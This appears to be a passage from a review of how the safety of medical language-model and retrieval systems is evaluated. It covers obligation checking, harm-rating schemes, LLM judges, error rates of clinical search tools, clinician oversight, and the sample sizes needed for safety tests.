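*VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) treats naming a disease as obliging a model to make certain checks, and directly measures whether the model meets those obligations. Cao and Chen used 2,563 guidelines and reference documents to build a profile of each lung disease, which physicians then reviewed. Each profile lists the disease's typical presentation, the findings for and against it, the conditions it resembles, the tests it calls for, and what a doctor must settle before closing the case. A language model compares the reasoning with the profile and marks each obligation as satisfied, unresolved or violated. Information that nobody has gathered yet counts as unresolved, not as a negative finding.

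The team tested models on 188 real cases that unfold in three stages. A model sees early test results only for the tests it ordered, so a poor plan deprives it of evidence later. An AI judge then compared each model's work with specialists' annotations and scored six parts of it from 0 to 1:

| Part of the work | GPT-5.5 alone | GPT-5.5 with VeriDx |
|---|---|---|
| First list of possible diagnoses | 0.78 | 0.88 |
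| Revising the list after new evidence | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Choosing tests | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Final diagnosis | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Evidence given for the diagnosis | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Treatment | 0.61 | 0.66 |

GPT-5.5 did much better on the final diagnosis than on choosing tests, which suggests that it reached many right diagnoses without first choosing the right tests. But these scores are averages over all cases, so they don't show how many of the correct diagnoses had unmet obligations. VeriDx improved the scores by removing diagnoses that the evidence contradicted and adding missing alternatives and tests.

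In another experiment, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.88 when specialists' lists of diagnoses and test plans replaced its own. The specialists' second list probably included the right diagnosis and few others, which would have left the model little to work out, so the increase may not show that early failures cause wrong diagnoses. Replacing only the first list and plan raised accuracy to 0.36. The accuracy measure is also puzzling, because the much older and smaller Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.56 without help.

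### What studies of retrieval systems measure

Few evaluations look at obligations at all. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 studies of retrieval-based systems in health care from January 2024 to May 2026:

| What the studies did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed the retrieved evidence separately from the answer | 47 | 30% |
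| Checked whether the retrieved evidence supported the answer | 41 | 26% |
| Checked support for single claims, sentences or citations | 22 | 14% |
| Checked whether citations were correct | 12 | 8% |
| Tested how the system handled contradictory evidence | 9 | 6% |
| Included safety as a formal outcome | 45 | 29% |
| Tested the system with users or in a clinical workflow | 17 | 11% |
| Ran a prospective clinical study | 2 | 1% |
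| Monitored a system in real use | 3 | 2% |

The other 140 studies tested their systems only offline. Of the 45 studies that assessed safety, 22 mainly used a general safety or harm score, while 10 measured specific outcomes such as missed contraindications or patients sent home too soon. Human raters took part in 94 studies, but only 26 of these reported how well the raters agreed. The review's search terms included words for evaluation, so it may have missed studies that tested their systems less thoroughly.

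A typical offline measure is how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer. Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*, used several such measures on 109 questions. When they added a step to refine the answers, one score fell by 13% and another rose by 24%. Neither change shows whether the answers became safer, because an answer that drops the word "not" from a warning still shares nearly all its words with the reference.

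Safety scores can also miss factual errors. *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* (Jamil, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish system that scored 0.93 for caution and 0.91 for keeping to its sources. But an answer that urges the patient to see a doctor can still name the wrong drug.

### Rating harm

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, rate the actions that an answer recommends. They adapted 100 cases from written consultations between primary care doctors and specialists at Stanford. For each case they listed things a doctor might do, 4,249 in all, and three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9:

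| Rating | Meaning | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 8 or 9 | The doctor should do it | Leaving it out (omission) |
| 4, 5 or 6 | Uncertain | Nothing |
| 1, 2 or 3 | The doctor should not do it | Recommending it (commission) |

A rating's distance from 5 shows the severity of the harm. Ratings of 3 and 7 mean mild harm, 2 and 8 moderate harm, and 1 and 9 severe harm. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

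In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. GPT-5.5 recommended withholding the next dose and referring her to an allergy specialist, while Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving her drugs to reduce the reaction and then going ahead with the infusion. Under this scheme, a model loses marks for a false background fact, such as a wrong mechanism, only if that error changes its recommendation.

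For 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, the three ratings lay within two points of one another. Other teams found much less agreement. In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, three raters sorted 572 wrong exam options by how serious the consequences would be: low, moderate or high. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.18. The formula is

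κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The scale reads like that of Krippendorff's α. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the 95.5% allows near misses and includes agreement by chance. The tasks also differed. Wu and colleagues' physicians rated a concrete action for a particular patient, while the radiology raters had to imagine what might follow from a wrong exam answer.

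In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, a study of advice on bone stress injuries, raters also agreed less about harm than about any other quality. Whether advice is harmful depends on the patient and on what the doctor does next, so raters can agree that a sentence is false and still disagree about how dangerous it is. In MedMisBench, the measured rate of serious harm fell by nearly half when two reviewers had to agree.

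### Models as judges of harm

Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so many teams use language models as judges. Wu and colleagues used one only to identify which of the listed actions an answer contained. It agreed with physicians (κ = 0.80) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.78). This is good evidence that a model can do the matching, but not much evidence about whether it can judge harm, because the physicians had already done that. The model also often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it.

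*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) uses five models to judge harm. Each model scores an answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, including false information, distress, cost and loss of privacy. An answer is critical if the median score for any kind of harm reaches 0.4. By this standard, 13.4% of the small model Ministral-14B's answers to MedQA questions were critical, compared with 2.9% for PubMedQA.

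The judges tended to score very differently. Gemma 3 gave about twice the average score for social harm, and Qwen2.5-Coder gave less than half the average for false information. Taking the median limits the effect of one unusual judge, but it also discards a correct high score that only one judge gives. If four judges score an answer at 0.2 and the fifth scores it at 0.9 because it contains a fatal dose, the median is 0.2. Ministral-14B was one of the five judges, so it helped to grade its own answers.

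AI judges miss some of the potential harm that clinicians identify. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians reached 106 consensus verdicts of "high potential for harm", and the AI judges matched between 77% and 85% of them.

A judge that relies on an answer key or a checklist makes mistakes where the key or checklist is wrong or incomplete. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), which tests question answering on hospital records, an emergency physician audited the automatic scores and traced 63% of the judge's false negatives to mistakes in the reference answers. Checklists miss errors that their writers did not foresee. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports that checking claims against search results worked best on errors that are hard to put in a checklist, such as fabricated evidence and wrong doses. But the check also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody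 verified whether those flags were right.

### How serious the errors are

Wu and colleagues tested 20 general models and four clinical search tools. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. AMBOSS, a medical reference company, says its own tool had the lowest rate. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. The error rates assume that a doctor follows the answer exactly and adds nothing, so they are not rates of injury. The cases were also hard enough that a primary care doctor had sent them to a specialist.

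Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026) found a similar imbalance with an AI judge that scored harmful statements and harmful omissions separately. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for statements and 1.13 for omissions, while Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.60 and 2.28. Claim-by-claim checking can't catch these omissions. In *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026), Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues expect tools that overlook relevant case facts in patient records to be a bigger problem than tools that invent facts.

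Clinicians also leave things out. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a Kenyan study, clinicians' written answers had an estimated 11% chance of a high rating for avoiding critical omissions, compared with over 90% for each of the five models. Clinicians may write down less than they would do for a real patient, but a fair test of an AI system has to compare it with the care patients would otherwise get.

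*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) rates the severity of errors about case facts. An automatic grader flagged 78 of 1,664 answers. An oncologist reviewed those 78 and judged that 15 were correct, 15 contained insignificant errors and 48, or about 3% of all answers, contained clinically significant errors. The true figure could be higher, because the oncologist did not review the answers that the grader had passed. In 35 pairs of differently worded questions with the same meaning, the model got one right and the other wrong, and 16 of those wrong answers were clinically significant.

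### Search tools that doctors use

OpenEvidence answers doctors' questions from medical journals and other sources, and receives over a million queries a day, according to *Utility of the Medical Knowledge AI Copilot, OpenEvidence*. But a systematic review, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, found only 11 early evaluations of it. In these, the tool sometimes misinterpreted evidence it had cited accurately, and it often reinforced doctors' decisions instead of changing them.

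In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians from six countries searched OpenEvidence for ten common conditions. They rated about 88% of the answers as completely or almost entirely accurate, but comprehensiveness scored only 73%. The raters also wrote the paper, and an "almost entirely accurate" answer could still contain a dangerous error. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) reported reassuring results on triage, the decision on how urgently a patient needs care, but an earlier test found that the consumer assistant ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies.

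Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, tested restricting web search to approved sites as a simple way to make it safer. They put 130 neurology questions to three versions of the search assistant Perplexity. Each version answered every question four times from the open web and four times from the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. OpenEvidence answered the same questions. Two neurologists, who did not know which system had written each answer, rated all 3,640 answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong. Their ratings agreed well (κ = 0.86).

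| System | Correct, open web | Correct, approved sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |
| OpenEvidence (own collection) | – | 82.5% |

The restriction cut Sonar's rate of wrong answers by about a third, from 11.7%. It hardly changed the rate for the two stronger versions, which improved mostly because inaccurate answers became correct. The raters classed potentially harmful answers as "wrong", so the restriction probably improved these two versions' safety less than the table suggests.

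This was also close to a best case, since the questions came from the Academy's guidelines and the approved sites publish those guidelines. A hospital would have to choose its sites before knowing the questions. The raters could call an answer correct despite minor errors in its reasoning, so although 89% of the answers were rated correct, fewer may have been free of false claims.

Studies disagree about whether specialised tools are better than general models. In Wu and colleagues' test, the four clinical search tools beat the four best general models. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes the abstract of a study in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI, on MedQA, HealthBench and 100 real queries from physicians. Twelve clinicians judged the answers to the physicians' queries without knowing their source. JMIR, a publisher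 of medical journals, quotes an expert who thinks the general models' fluent style gives them an advantage in such ratings. Wu and colleagues compared answers with a list of actions, which rewards completeness more than style.

### Whether clinicians catch the errors

An error in an answer injures a patient only if the clinician misses it and acting on it does damage. The rate of injury is therefore

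*e* × *m* × *u*

where *e* is the share of answers with a potentially harmful error, *m* is the share of those errors that clinicians act on, and *u* is the chance that acting on one injures the patient. Nearly all the studies above measure only *e*.

*CARE* (2026) gives limited evidence on *m*. Three clinicians reviewed AI-written summaries with and without a system that flags likely omissions and invented statements. They found 50.4% of the omissions without the system. Coverage rose to 79.0% with it, but this figure includes omissions that the system flagged and the clinician did not mark. When they had the flags, the clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of the sentences with invented content and left the rest unchanged. The study had only three readers and no real patients, so these numbers are very uncertain, but they don't support the idea that a doctor's review will catch most errors.

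Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians each wrote management plans for six cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but the physicians often left out the model's good suggestions, and their plans still scored lower than those of many AI systems working alone. Adding everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans would have given them higher scores than either they or the model achieved. The study does not report how often the physicians rejected bad advice.

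*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) is one of the few studies in working clinics. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, a tool called AI Consult reviewed clinicians' decisions during visits and raised alerts. In visits that triggered more alerts, clinicians who could see them made fewer treatment errors, as counted by GPT-4.1, than clinicians without the tool. This result doesn't show how often clinicians caught the AI's own errors. One clinician asked for the tool to be updated to current guidelines for groups such as pregnant women, which suggests that some users noticed out-of-date background knowledge.

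### How many answers a safety test needs

A test that finds no harmful answers is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a share *p* of a system's answers are harmful, the chance of finding none in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 answers, this is about 1%. On a service with a million queries a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 harmful answers a day.

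| Answers with no harm found | Highest rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 15 (each chatbot in the rectal prolapse study) | 18% |
| 24 (GPT-5.4 in the pancreatitis study) | 12% |
| 75 (all chatbots in the rectal prolapse study) | 3.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but many teams ask each question several times. Repeated answers to one question tend to be right or wrong together, so they carry less information. If each question has *m* answers with a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* answers are worth only about

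*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

In Wu and colleagues' data, the correlation between variants of the same case was 0.5 to 0.85. If the 300 answers come from 75 questions, each asked four times, with a correlation of 0.5, they give about as much information as 120 independent answers. The upper limit on the rate of harm then rises from 1% to 2.5%. Harm that the raters miss raises the limit further. With a judge that recognises only 77% of harmful answers, a limit of 1% would become about 1.3%.

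The questions also have to resemble those that people ask. A set of common questions includes few about rare diseases, new drugs or contraindications, where models are most likely to lack background knowledge. For example, in the deployed system that Caruzzo and colleagues examined, evidence about the wrong drug was nearly twice as common for recently approved drugs as overall.

One solution is to test more of the risky questions and then weight the results by how often each kind comes up. Suppose 10% of a hospital's questions are risky, and 5% of the answers to them are harmful, compared with 0.5% of the answers to the rest. The overall rate of harmful answers is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.95%. A random sample of 300 questions would include about 30 risky ones, and the chance that none of those 30 gets a harmful answer is 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%. If the team tested 300 risky questions instead, it could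 expect to find about 15 harmful answers.
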